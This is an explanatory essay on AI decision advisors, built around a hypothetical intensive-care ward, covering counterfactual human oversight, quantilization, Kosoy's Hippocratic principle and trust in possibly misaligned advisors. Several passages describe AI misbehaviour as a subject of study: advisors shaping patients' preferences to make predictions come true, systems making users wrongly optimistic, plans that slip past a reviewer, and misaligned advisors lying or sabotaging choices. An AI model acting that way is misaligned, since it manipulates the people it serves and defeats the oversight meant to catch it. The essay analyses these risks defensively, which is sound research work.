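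Sharadin objects to influencing people's preferences as a means to making predictions accurate. He doesn't object to all influence on preferences, since that would rule out using predictions at all. A hospital can make sure that its doctors gain nothing from a model's score, but he knows of no proposal in machine learning for establishing when a model lacks the incentive to influence preferences for the sake of accuracy. He concludes that ethics boards should block research with patients until developers can provide assurance that their models lack this incentive.

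As with other advisors, the incentive arises if developers retrain the model, or choose between versions of it, using the answers of people it has already influenced. For instance, they might ask patients who recover whether the model chose correctly, but some of those patients may have come to prefer the treatment they received. Consequence-invariant training, which was proposed later, is meant to provide roughly the assurance Sharadin wants, but it is hard to verify from a model's behaviour. Hospitals could use a simpler safeguard now by asking patients for their preferences before they or their doctors see any prediction.

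### Consulting a person very rarely

Paul Christiano's scheme for supervising autonomous systems, described in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, also separates the prediction from the decision it is about. The scheme is meant for systems that make too many decisions for people to review, such as those that trade assets or operate heavy machinery.

Whenever the system needs a person's judgement, it tosses a biased coin that might come up heads 0.001% of the time. It gives a person the relevant context and asks what to do only if the coin comes up heads. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. It can't predict the toss, so the cases where it consults a person are a random sample of all its decisions, as in training by random selection.

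A single person could oversee thousands of machines this way. The machines also don't have to wait for an answer, so the person can spend hours on a decision the system made in a second. Arbital also discusses a "democracy-in-the-loop", in which the system predicts how a whole electorate would respond.

The probability of consultation can't fall to zero, partly because people who are never consulted forget what they are supposed to do. The system also needs examples to learn from, though a capable one might need few. In Christiano's example, anyone who has heard a person say "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the person will object to dropping them.

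On the ward, this kind of advisor would predict the decision that would be made without its advice. The consulted clinicians must answer before they see the prediction, or they may simply confirm it.

### Does the guarantee hold?

Christiano claims that if the predictor is good, every failure of the system is either a prediction error or a failure that would also have occurred with human oversight. For a single decision, this is true almost by definition, because a system that correctly predicts what the person would say does what it would have done under supervision.

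But the claim doesn't limit how much harm the prediction errors can do. Suppose a trading system makes 10,000 decisions, and a person would veto ten of them as disastrous. A predictor that always predicts approval is right 99.9% of the time but misses all ten disasters. Consulting a person in a random 1% of cases gives about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the ten. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, the chance is about one in 10,000.

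Errors can also lead to more errors. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, cite a 2010 result about systems that learn by watching a person carry out a task of T steps. If the system errs with probability ε in situations the person would encounter, the bound on its errors over the task is T²ε, rather than the Tε one might expect. A single mistake can put the system in a situation the person would never have reached, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 4 errors instead of 0.2.

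Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, rather than in randomly chosen cases. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose one model of a clinician assigns probability 0.8 to giving care and 0.2 to withdrawing it, and another assigns 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator then gives care with probability 0.7, withdraws it with probability 0.2, and asks the clinician with probability 0.1.

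The imitator provably asks the person less and less often. The proofs also show that, with high probability over what the imitator learns, there is an upper limit on how likely an event is with the imitator in charge if it would be unlikely with the person in charge. In a toy example, an employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request, the imitator asked the employee about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The proofs assume that the person's true way of deciding is one of the models the imitator starts with. This was true in the toy example but is hard to ensure for a real clinician.

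The other half of Christiano's claim, about failures that human oversight would share, is less comforting if the system predicts approval instead of choices. Suppose a reviewer would mistakenly approve one harmful plan in 1,000. A system that searches thousands of plans for the most profitable one the reviewer would approve may well find one of these, especially if the harmful plans are unusually profitable. The claim still holds, because a real reviewer would have approved the same plan, but a person working alone would probably never have thought of it.

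### Two limits on the harm

Advisor deference means keeping an advisor's recommendations close to what the person would have decided without advice. There are two useful ways to measure this closeness, and each gives a limit on how much harm the advisor can do.

Let h(a) be the probability that the person would choose decision a without advice, g(a) the probability that the advisor recommends it, and ℓ(a) the expected loss if the person takes it. If the person follows every recommendation, and a decision works equally well whoever suggested it, the advice changes the expected loss by

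Σ g(a)ℓ(a) − Σ h(a)ℓ(a).

The total variation distance d, which is half the sum of |g(a) − h(a)| over all decisions a, is the amount of probability that has to move between decisions to turn h into g. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then at worst all this probability moves from decisions with a loss of 0 to decisions with a loss of 1. The expected loss therefore changes by at most d in either direction, a result called the distance bound.

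The ratio bound uses k, the largest factor by which the advisor makes any decision more likely. If g(a) ≤ k × h(a) for every decision and no loss is negative, then

Σ g(a)ℓ(a) ≤ k × Σ h(a)ℓ(a),

so the expected loss is at most k times what it would have been without advice. On the ward, the loss is the risk of death, which is 0.42 without advice.

| Recommendations | d | Limit from distance | k | Limit from ratio | Actual risk |
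| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care for a random 80%, withdrawal for 20% | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Always care | 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 0.525 | 0.30 |
| Always withdrawal | 0.8 | none below 1 | 5 | none below 1 | 0.90 |

Always recommending care lowers the risk to 0.3, but neither bound shows this. The bounds hold even if the advisor knows nothing about medicine, so they must allow for care being the worse option.

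The ratio bound is much stronger than the bound on d for rare disasters. Suppose the clinicians would order a lethal dose of a drug once in 100,000 cases. An advisor with d = 0.01 could recommend that dose in 1% of cases, about a thousand times as often. An advisor with k = 1.25 could recommend it at most 1.25 times in 100,000. Limiting k also keeps d at or below 1 − 1/k, but limiting d does not limit k.

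Both bounds weaken when people make a series of decisions. If the advisor can make each of 20 decisions 1.25 times as likely, it can make a particular sequence of them about 87 times as likely (1.25²⁰).

### Choosing from the person's better decisions

An advisor can improve on a person while respecting the ratio bound. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a method called quantilization. The institute's *New paper* (2015) announced it as an alternative to systems that maximise a goal without limit. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by some measure of success, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from these at random in proportion to how likely the person would be to take them. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so k = 1/q. On the ward, a quantilizer with q = 0.8 that ranks treatments by survival always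 recommends care.

According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), quantilization's guarantee requires a measure of success that errs mainly by overrating actions. If the measure can also badly underrate good actions, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee.

He then tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the system received a misleading measure of success. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned points for how far right it was, so a system that maximised the points parked on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers did better than maximisers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in a game about teaching a figure to hop, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the car game and in a pinball game, which was the only one of the three for which the guarantee held.

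*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the problem of where a trustworthy set of actions would come from. The decisions a user would make alone are a natural candidate, but the advisor has to estimate them, and they may get worse as the user comes to depend on it. Choosing q is also risky, because lowering it can seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails.

### The Hippocratic principle

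AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle in March 2021. It requires that an AI not make things worse, in expectation and judged by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled the task alone. An AI could satisfy this by leaving every decision to the user, so the hard part is also being useful. Steven Byrnes explains her solution in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*.

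The AI and the user share one set of controls, such as a keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the user act. The user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail over the next hour, day or month if the AI stops helping. The AI learns by observation what the user tends to do and which actions later make the user more optimistic. It can't pick whichever actions produce the most optimism, because some, such as getting the user drunk, would make the user wrongly optimistic.

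Kosoy uses quantilization to limit this danger. In Byrnes's example, the user sees a 99% chance of getting through the next hour without disaster. If that is accurate, the user's own behaviour leads to disaster at most 1% of the time. The AI draws five things the user might do in that hour at random from its model of the user, and chooses the one it expects to leave the user most optimistic. Even if the AI mistakes every disaster for a success, it can choose a disaster only if at least one of the five draws is a disaster. The chance of that is at most 5%, which is the ratio bound with k = 5.

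The AI takes over for the hour only if it expects the benefits to outweigh this extra risk. Suppose a disaster would ruin the task, and the user working alone has a 40% chance of eventual success. The AI must then raise the chance of success to at least 0.40/0.95, or about 42%, if no disaster occurs. After the hour, the user reports again and the AI repeats the calculation.

The period has to be short, such as an hour, because people mostly want help with tasks at which they would probably fail. If the user has a 60% chance of failing eventually, a limit of five times that chance is above 100% and rules nothing out. But even someone attempting a nearly impossible task is unlikely to fail disastrously in the next hour, so a limit of five times that smaller risk can still be useful. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions and shows that finding the best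 quantilizing strategy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

The argument assumes that the user judges the risk of disaster accurately and that the error in the AI's model of the user is limited. Byrnes doubts that anyone can prove the second assumption for a very capable system without first solving other safety problems. To predict the user better than the user can, the system may have to plan and pursue goals of its own, and it might then aim for something other than accuracy. Kosoy compares her approach to cryptography, where a proof covers every attack that its assumptions allow, without anyone having to list them. She later noted that her original algorithm was not entirely right and posted a revised version.

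### What imitation loses

Limits on harm also limit improvement. An advisor with d = 0.05 can save at most five more patients in 100, however much information it has. The ratio bound is stricter for new treatments. If a new treatment would cut the risk of death to 0.1 but no clinician on the ward would prescribe it, then h(a) = 0, and an advisor with any finite k can never recommend it.

An advisor can do better than the person while staying close to what they would do. Christiano's system can predict what a person would conclude after hours of thought. Kosoy describes a chess program that repeatedly finds a few moves leading to a good position. Its user would recognise the position as good but would reach it alone only by luck. She expects such a program to play much better than its user, though not as well as a program that isn't restricted to such moves.

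An advisor that imitates a person can also do worse than that person, who may know things the advisor doesn't. In an earlier example, clinicians could see which patients were frail but the records didn't show it, and intensive care helped frail patients a little. Now suppose intensive care harms frail patients, while the average risks remain 0.3 with it and 0.9 without it.

| Patients | With intensive care | Without intensive care |
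| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 who look robust | 0.15 | 0.975 |
| 20 who look frail | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| All 100 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Of every 100 patients, 80 are robust and 20 are frail. When clinicians give care only to the robust patients, 12 robust and 12 frail patients die, for a total of 24. The advisor sees the same record for every patient, so it can't tell the two groups apart. It predicts the clinicians' decisions most accurately by always predicting care, which is right 80% of the time. If the clinicians then treat that prediction as a recommendation and give care to everyone, 30 patients in 100 die.

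An advisor that recommends care for a random 80% of patients does even worse. Deaths rise to 42 in 100, because some robust patients lose care and some frail ones receive it. Both bounds hold only if h describes what the clinicians would do given everything they know about the patient. They would never withdraw care from a robust patient, so the true k is infinite and the true d averages 0.32. Judged by the records, however, the advisor matches the clinicians perfectly, with d = 0 and k = 1, and the bounds wrongly imply that nothing will change.

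### Asking what the clinician intends

The advisor can recover some of this information by asking what the human intends to do. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, treat the clinician's intended treatment as another feature of the patient. If clinicians intend to withdraw care only from frail patients, the advisor can infer from that intention that a patient is frail, even if nobody recorded it.

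The advisor's recommendation can still differ from the intention. There are two treatments on the ward, so the advisor can work out whether to overrule a plan to withdraw care by comparing two death rates:

1. the death rate when clinicians decide alone, which comes from ordinary records;
2. the death rate if every patient received intensive care, which might come from a randomised trial.

If everyone receives care, treatment changes only for the patients from whom clinicians would have withdrawn it. Any difference between the two rates is therefore due to those patients. In the table above, the rates are 0.24 and 0.30, so care would harm them and the advisor should accept the plan to withdraw it. In the earlier example, where care helped frail patients, the rates were 0.356 and 0.30, so the advisor should overrule the plan and recommend care.

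An advisor that had only the records and the trial averages for each treatment, and didn't ask about intentions, would recommend care for everyone in both examples. Stensrud and colleagues prove that the best rule using the intention is at least as good as both the best rule without it and the clinicians alone. This is because a rule that can use the intention can also ignore it or always follow it.

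Sometimes the best rule is to do the opposite of what the doctor intends. Stensrud and colleagues give an example from the 19th century, when doctors admitted women to elite teaching hospitals if they expected complications. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that these women were dying more often of childbed fever. Their doctors often came straight from autopsies without washing their hands. For some groups of women, the best rule would have been to admit those the doctors planned to send elsewhere and turn away those they planned to admit. An advisor that imitated the doctors would have kept sending women to the more dangerous wards.

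The researchers applied the method to data on 13,011 patients at 48 British hospitals, whose doctors had to decide whether to admit them to intensive care within four hours. They had no randomised trial, so they relied on how full the unit was, which affects who gets a bed and which they assumed has no other effect on survival.

| Who or what decides | Estimated seven-day survival | 95% confidence interval |
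| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors alone | 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Best rule from age, sex and organ failure score | 0.93 | 0.40 to 1.00 |
| Best rule that also uses the doctor's intention | 0.97 | 0.77 to 1.00 |

The estimates rise in the order the theory predicts, but the intervals are so wide that either rule could be worse than the doctors. The proof is about the best possible rule, and a rule estimated from limited data may perform worse.

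Past records show the doctors' intentions, because without an advisor they did what they intended. Once the advisor is in use, someone has to ask doctors what they intend before they see a recommendation, as with the baseline predictor. The advisor could instead display what it would recommend for each possible intention, so doctors don't have to disclose theirs, but the guarantee no longer holds if they overrule the advisor.

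Stensrud and colleagues warn that intentions may change once doctors know that an algorithm uses them. On the ward where intensive care harms frail patients, the advisor has learned to rely on the clinicians' plans. If busy clinicians start entering "intensive care" without examining the patient, and half of the frail patients then get it, deaths rise from 24 to 27 in 100.

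## When can a person safely rely on each kind of forecast?

Even when an advisor takes the clinicians' plans into account, they still have to decide how much weight to give its forecasts. The simplest policy is to take each forecast as it stands, so that on hearing p the person's own probability becomes p:

π(event | the advisor announces p) = p,

where π stands for the person's probabilities. Philosophers call this condition Reflection, and it is the strictest form of human deference. Whether a person can sensibly meet it depends on which event the forecast is about. A person may also have good reason to let an advisor decide without believing its exact numbers.

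### Believing an advisor and letting it decide

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue that Reflection is too strict. It fails for experts who are "modest", meaning not certain that their own opinions are the ones worth deferring to. In one example, there are two possible situations, a and b. The expert's probability for a is 0.7 if a is the case and 0.4 if b is. Anyone who learns that the expert's probability for a is 0.7 can work out that a is the case, so their own probability for a should be 1.

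A popular repair, adopting the opinion the expert would have after learning what its own opinion is, is too permissive. Suppose an advisor gives a 20% chance of infection to every patient who has one and an 80% chance to every patient who doesn't. If the advisor learned that its forecast for a patient was 20%, it would conclude that the patient was infected, and so would a clinician who knew this pattern. The repaired condition therefore holds, but anyone who let the advisor prescribe antibiotics based on its forecasts would treat the uninfected patients instead of the infected ones.

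Dorst and his co-authors propose instead that you defer to an expert if you would rather have any decision made with the expert's opinions than with your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust, which is roughly that if you learn the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least t, your own estimate should also be at least t. Both are equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends the accuracy result from measures that score one quantity at a time to measures that score all of a person's opinions together.

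People usually defer to an advisor only on some questions, as they do to a weather forecaster. Even if the advisor has no doubts about itself, it can make sense to trust its decisions on a single question without adopting its numbers. For example, an advisor might give a 50% chance of infection to every patient who has one and 30% to every patient who doesn't. A clinician who would otherwise put the chance at 42% for everyone should prefer the advisor's numbers for any decision that depends on whether the patient is infected, because they are always closer to the truth than hers. But on hearing 50%, she should become certain that the patient is infected, because the advisor gives that number only to infected patients.

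*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should treat an AI system's output as part of their total evidence. According to the paper, this helps them keep their expertise and gives an epistemic reason for human oversight, in addition to the moral ones. For example, a clinician who sees that a patient is frail would combine that observation with the forecast.

Letting an advisor decide makes sense only if it can be trusted on the question that settles the decision. For example, whether a patient has an infection settles whether antibiotics will help. A prediction that a patient will die doesn't show which treatment is better, because the risk of death depends on the treatment. Before letting the advisor decide on intensive care, clinicians would have to trust its estimates of that risk both with intensive care and without it.

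### Correct forecasts can be poor guides

On the futility ward, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 both satisfy Reflection, because each is accurate once the clinicians have read it. Calibration therefore can't show whether the ward made a good decision. Following the 0.9 forecast leads to 90 deaths in 100 patients, compared with 42 without an advisor.

A clinician who hasn't yet decided can't use such a forecast to choose a treatment. The figure of 0.9 is correct only because the ward is going to withdraw care. If she takes it as the risk under continued care, she overestimates that risk by 0.6. A relative who has no say in the treatment can rely on the 0.9 figure.

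The clinicians also cannot correct a slightly dishonest forecast by working out the true risk and acting on that instead. Under the proportional rule, where they give care with probability p, the best-scoring report is 0.545 and the true risk after they read it is 0.573. If they acted on 0.573, they would give care more often and the risk would fall to 0.556.

A person can rely on a forecast of the unadvised outcome only for what would happen without the advice. A clinician who reads a forecast of 0.42 still doesn't know her patient's risk now that she has the advice. Similarly, she can believe a prediction that she had a 0.8 probability of continuing care without advice, but she can't infer from it whether continuing is wise.

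### How much can small errors cost?

Action-conditional forecasts give the clinicians the numbers they need, and small errors in them can do only limited harm. Let r_a be the true risk of death under decision a and p_a the stated risk, and suppose that no stated risk is wrong by more than e. The clinicians choose decision c, which has the lowest stated risk, but b is really the best. Then

r_c ≤ p_c + e ≤ p_b + e ≤ r_b + 2e.

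The first step uses the error limit for c, the second holds because c looked at least as good as b, and the third uses the error limit for b. Choosing the decision that looks best therefore adds at most 2e to the risk.

With e = 0.1, the bound allows up to 20 extra deaths per 100 patients. On the ward there would be none, because the two treatments' risks differ by 0.6 and errors below 0.3 can't reverse their order. Errors matter more when the options have similar risks. Suppose the ward also offers the three-day trial of intensive care, with its risk of 0.35. If e is 0.04, the advisor might state 0.34 for full care and 0.31 for the trial. The clinicians would then choose the trial, and 5 more patients in 100 would die, which is within the bound of 8.

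The limit e has to cover every decision, including those that nobody takes, so a longer list of decisions tends to need a larger e. If an advisor forecasts the results of 1,000 treatment plans, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest error will typically be about 0.07. The bound is then 0.14, although most of the forecasts are off by less than 0.02.

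The forecasts must also describe what would happen if the ward imposed each decision. On the ward where clinicians could see frailty, the forecast of 0.20 matched the records but is off by 0.10 for an imposed decision.

When clinicians decide alone, 42 patients in 100 die, 12 more than under the best treatment. Following the forecasts is therefore at least as good as deciding alone if e is at most 0.06. But the bound is relative only to the best single treatment for everyone with the same record. On the ward where intensive care harmed frail patients, following perfectly accurate forecasts for the average patient would have raised deaths from 24 to 30 in 100.

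| Target | What a correct forecast describes | Data that can check it | Can the reader adopt it? | Is following it at least as good as deciding alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed outcome | What happens after people read it | Ordinary records from after deployment | Yes, but several forecasts may pass this test | Not guaranteed: 0.9 leads to 90 deaths, against 42 |
| Unadvised outcome | What would have happened without advice | Randomly withheld forecasts, or intentions recorded in advance plus outcomes | Only about the world without advice | Not guaranteed: it depends on how people use the number |
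| Action-conditional forecast | What happens under each decision | Random assignment, or records that include everything relevant the person knew | Yes, if advice affects the outcome only through the decision | Yes, if errors are small enough and the person has no useful extra knowledge |
| Unadvised decision | What the person would have decided alone | Decisions made before seeing the advice | Yes, as a belief about their own choice | About as good, if the prediction reflects everything the person knows |

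### When the advisor may be misaligned

The guarantees in the table assume that the advisor reports its honest estimate. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) ask what a person should do if it might not. In their model, the advisor reports its belief truthfully with a known probability α, and otherwise can send any message. The person chooses the rule that gives the best expected result if the misaligned advisor does as much damage as possible. Dworczak and Smolin use this worst case because the person can't rule out any form of misalignment, not because they assume a misaligned system is hostile.

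The best rule uses a "trust region", a set of beliefs that the person accepts at face value. If a report falls outside the region, the person replaces it with the closest belief inside, where closeness depends on how much worse off the person would be using the replacement if the report were true. For a yes-or-no question, the region is an interval, so the person replaces any report outside it with the nearer endpoint.

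In their medical example, an AI system reads an X-ray and reports the probability that a patient is sick. A doctor has separate evidence from an interview and decides whether to order more tests. Each source alone is equally likely to give any probability between 0 and 1, and the two kinds of mistake are equally costly. If α is above 1/2, the trust region runs from L to 1 − L, where

L = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α.

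With α = 0.75, the region runs from 0.36 to 0.64. Suppose the AI reports 0.95 and the doctor's own evidence gives 0.2. If she used the report unchanged, Bayes' rule would give a probability of 0.83 and she would order the tests. Clipping the report to 0.64 lowers the probability to 0.31, so she doesn't order them.

Counting cases shows where 0.64 comes from. In 1,000 cases, the advisor is aligned in 750, and in 270 of those it honestly reports more than 0.64. These reports average 0.82, so about 221 of the 270 patients are sick. The advisor is misaligned in the other 250 cases. To do the most damage, it gives a high report in the 125 cases where it thinks the patient is probably healthy, and about 31 of those patients are sick. The doctor therefore sees 395 high reports, and about 253 of those patients, or 64%, are sick.

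The region widens slowly as α rises. It runs from 0.24 to 0.76 when α is 0.9, and from 0.08 to 0.92 when α is 0.99. If missing a sick patient is the worse mistake, the region shifts upwards, so the doctor trusts high reports more and low reports less.

When there are only two possibilities and α is 1/2 or less, the doctor should ignore the advisor, because a misaligned advisor can lie often enough to cancel out the honest reports. When there are more than two, a less trustworthy advisor can still be useful. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely diseases and an aligned advisor always names the right one. With α = 0.3, a doctor who follows the advisor is right at least 30% of the time, even if every misaligned report is a lie, compared with 25% for a doctor who guesses.

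If the person has only two options and no private information, the best rule is generally to follow the advisor completely or not at all. Take the ward where intensive care harms frail patients, but suppose that only the advisor can tell who is frail. With honest advice 24 patients in 100 die. If the advisor reverses every recommendation, 96 die. Clinicians who ignore it give everyone care and lose 30. They should follow it only if

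24α + 96(1 − α) < 30,

which means that α has to be above about 0.92. Honest advice would save only 6 patients in 100, while sabotage would kill 66 more.

Someone still has to estimate α, and the model doesn't include a method for doing so. The model also assumes that the report can't change the fact it describes. That is reasonable for a report on whether a patient is already sick, but not for a single forecast of whether the patient will die. Clinicians on the ward would therefore have to apply the rule to existing facts about the patient or to the risk under each treatment.

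### Can the records show who knows more?

A ward's records can't show whether its clinicians were right to overrule the advisor, because they don't show what would have happened if the clinicians had followed its advice. Suppose the clinicians continue care for 20 patients against the advisor's recommendation, and 18 of them die. The advisor was right if only 12 would have died without care, but the clinicians were right if all 20 would have.

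*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies this problem over many rounds. In each round, an adviser recommends an option, a decision-maker chooses one, and an outside observer sees only the result of the option chosen. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more, and the observer wants to find out which. If both pick the option they think is best, the observer can't tell from the data whether following the adviser would have worked better.

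The answer changes if both want the observer to pick them, because they then choose with the test in mind. Babichenko considers tests that score every round and pick a winner by average score. If the two choose at the same time, one such test identifies the better-informed one. If one sees the other's choice first, no such test works in general. When one option is safe and the other risky, a test can work if the adviser chooses first, but not if the decision-maker does.

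A scoring test that identifies the better-informed party can still lead to bad decisions, because the decision-maker is trying to win the test and may choose options that are bad for the people affected. With two options, no such test can secure more than half of the welfare that the best decisions would produce, and choosing at random already secures half.

When two experts forecast the same observable event, observers can identify the better-informed one, and such tests usually encourage honest forecasts. Babichenko's results don't cover a common situation on the ward, in which the clinicians and the advisor each know things the other doesn't. A trial that randomly withholds advice, like the one with judges in Dane County, can instead measure whether the advice improves decisions.

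### Advising only when it helps

An advisor can also make misplaced reliance less likely by staying silent when the person is likely to do better alone. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, analyzed data from an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether criminal defendants would violate the terms of their release. In 36% of cases, the person's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's. In 32% of those cases, people made their prediction worse after seeing the algorithm's.

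Noti and Chen then trained a policy to decide when to show the algorithm's forecast, using 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without advice. For each new case, the policy uses the description of the defendant, the algorithm's forecast and the person's first prediction. It shows the forecast only if it predicts that the algorithm will be more accurate than the person.

In a test of the policy, 1,096 online workers each predicted the risk for 50 defendants, making 54,800 predictions in total. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, and the linear score is 1 minus the absolute error. A false alarm is a risk estimate above 30% for someone who didn't violate the terms, and a missed violation is a lower estimate for someone who did.

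| When people saw the forecast | Quadratic score | Linear score | False alarms | Missed violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | 53% | 36% |
| In random cases | 0.755 | 0.578 | 39% | 44% |
| Always, after a first prediction | 0.770 | 0.578 | 38% | 42% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 0.622 | 23% | 51% |
| Whenever the algorithm was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 0.653 | 20% | 38% |

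The learned policy showed the forecast in 37% of cases and was right about whether to show it 74% of the time. People who used the policy scored significantly higher than those who always saw the forecast. The last row shows how much a perfect policy could add, but such a policy would require knowing the outcome in advance.

People also responded more strongly to advice when they saw it less often. Among those shown it in random cases, the correlation between how often they saw a forecast and how often they adopted it exactly was −0.23. People who always saw the forecast began to imitate it. The algorithm never predicted zero risk, and they almost stopped predicting it too. People without advice predicted zero 10.5% of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did. With the learned policy, people still predicted zero 11% of the time.

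The improvement is less impressive when compared with giving the same answer every time. About 33% of the defendants in the dataset had violated their terms, so always answering 30% would earn a quadratic score of about 0.78, as good as people with the learned policy. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, so the people who always saw its forecast would have scored higher by copying it. The linear score is a poor guide because it isn't proper, meaning it can reward people for reporting a probability they don't believe. Always answering zero would earn a linear score of about 0.67, more than any group in the experiment earned.

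The policy also led people to miss more violations, so whether it improved decisions depends on how much worse a missed violation is than a false alarm. The participants weren't judges, and no prediction could change the outcomes, which had happened years earlier.

An advisor that decides when to give advice should also consider whether people will follow it. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let the advisor "defer", which leaves the person to act as usual, and penalize it by β each time it gives advice. They prove that the best policy gives advice only where doing so can gain at least β more than giving no advice from then on.

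In the model, adherence is the probability that the person takes the recommended action. On the ward, clinicians continue care 80% of the time without advice. If adherence to a recommendation of care is 95%, the risk of death falls by 0.09, from 0.42 to 0.33. The advisor then recommends care if β = 0.05 but defers if β = 0.1. If adherence is 70%, the recommendation makes care less likely than it is without advice and raises the risk to 0.48, so the advisor should say nothing even if β = 0.

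Reading advice also takes time, especially when it contradicts the person's first judgement. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, account for this time and train an advisor to suit each expert's strengths and habits. It gives advice only when it predicts that the advice will add value. In their simulations, based partly on real data about human behaviour, such advisors added more value than standard ones, which sometimes left experts worse off than if they had decided alone.

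### Restricting the person's choice

Another kind of system removes unlikely answers and makes the person choose from the rest. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* with pictures from 16 categories. For each picture, a classifier produced a list of plausible categories, called a prediction set.

The sets came from conformal prediction, which uses pictures with known answers to set the cutoff for which answers count as plausible. The designer chooses a miss rate, such as 5%, and the set contains the true answer in about 95% of cases. A lower miss rate means larger sets, which make the person's task harder. In the strict version of the system, people had to choose from the set. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and give a different answer.

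The study collected 194,407 predictions from 2,751 people. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8%. People did better with the strict version than with the lenient one across the whole range of competitive miss rates. On average, people made poor use of the freedom to overrule the system.

To find the best miss rate, the researchers assume that anyone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. A single response therefore provides information about lists the person never saw, and an algorithm can learn how a person would do with all 120 possible cutoffs in about seven rounds instead of 120. No experiment can confirm the assumption directly, because a person can see a picture for the first time only once. On average, though, people in the study did better with shorter lists, except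 on very easy pictures.

Under the same assumption, the strict system can turn a person's correct answer into a wrong one only by leaving that answer off its list, so a 5% miss rate can lower accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points. People who were right 76% of the time on their own would be right at least about 71% of the time with the system.

This limit disappears if the system may be misaligned, because it could leave out the true answer every time. Suppose a strict system raises accuracy to 90% when it works properly. A 16% chance of complete sabotage would bring the average back down to about 76%. The lenient version is less accurate, but it lets people overrule the system, which the strict version does not.

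A strict system for treatments would also be harder to check than one for pictures. Each picture had a known category that no answer could change, so the researchers could count how often the list left it out. If a ward's system removed the best treatment from the list, no patient would receive it, and the records would contain no evidence of the mistake.
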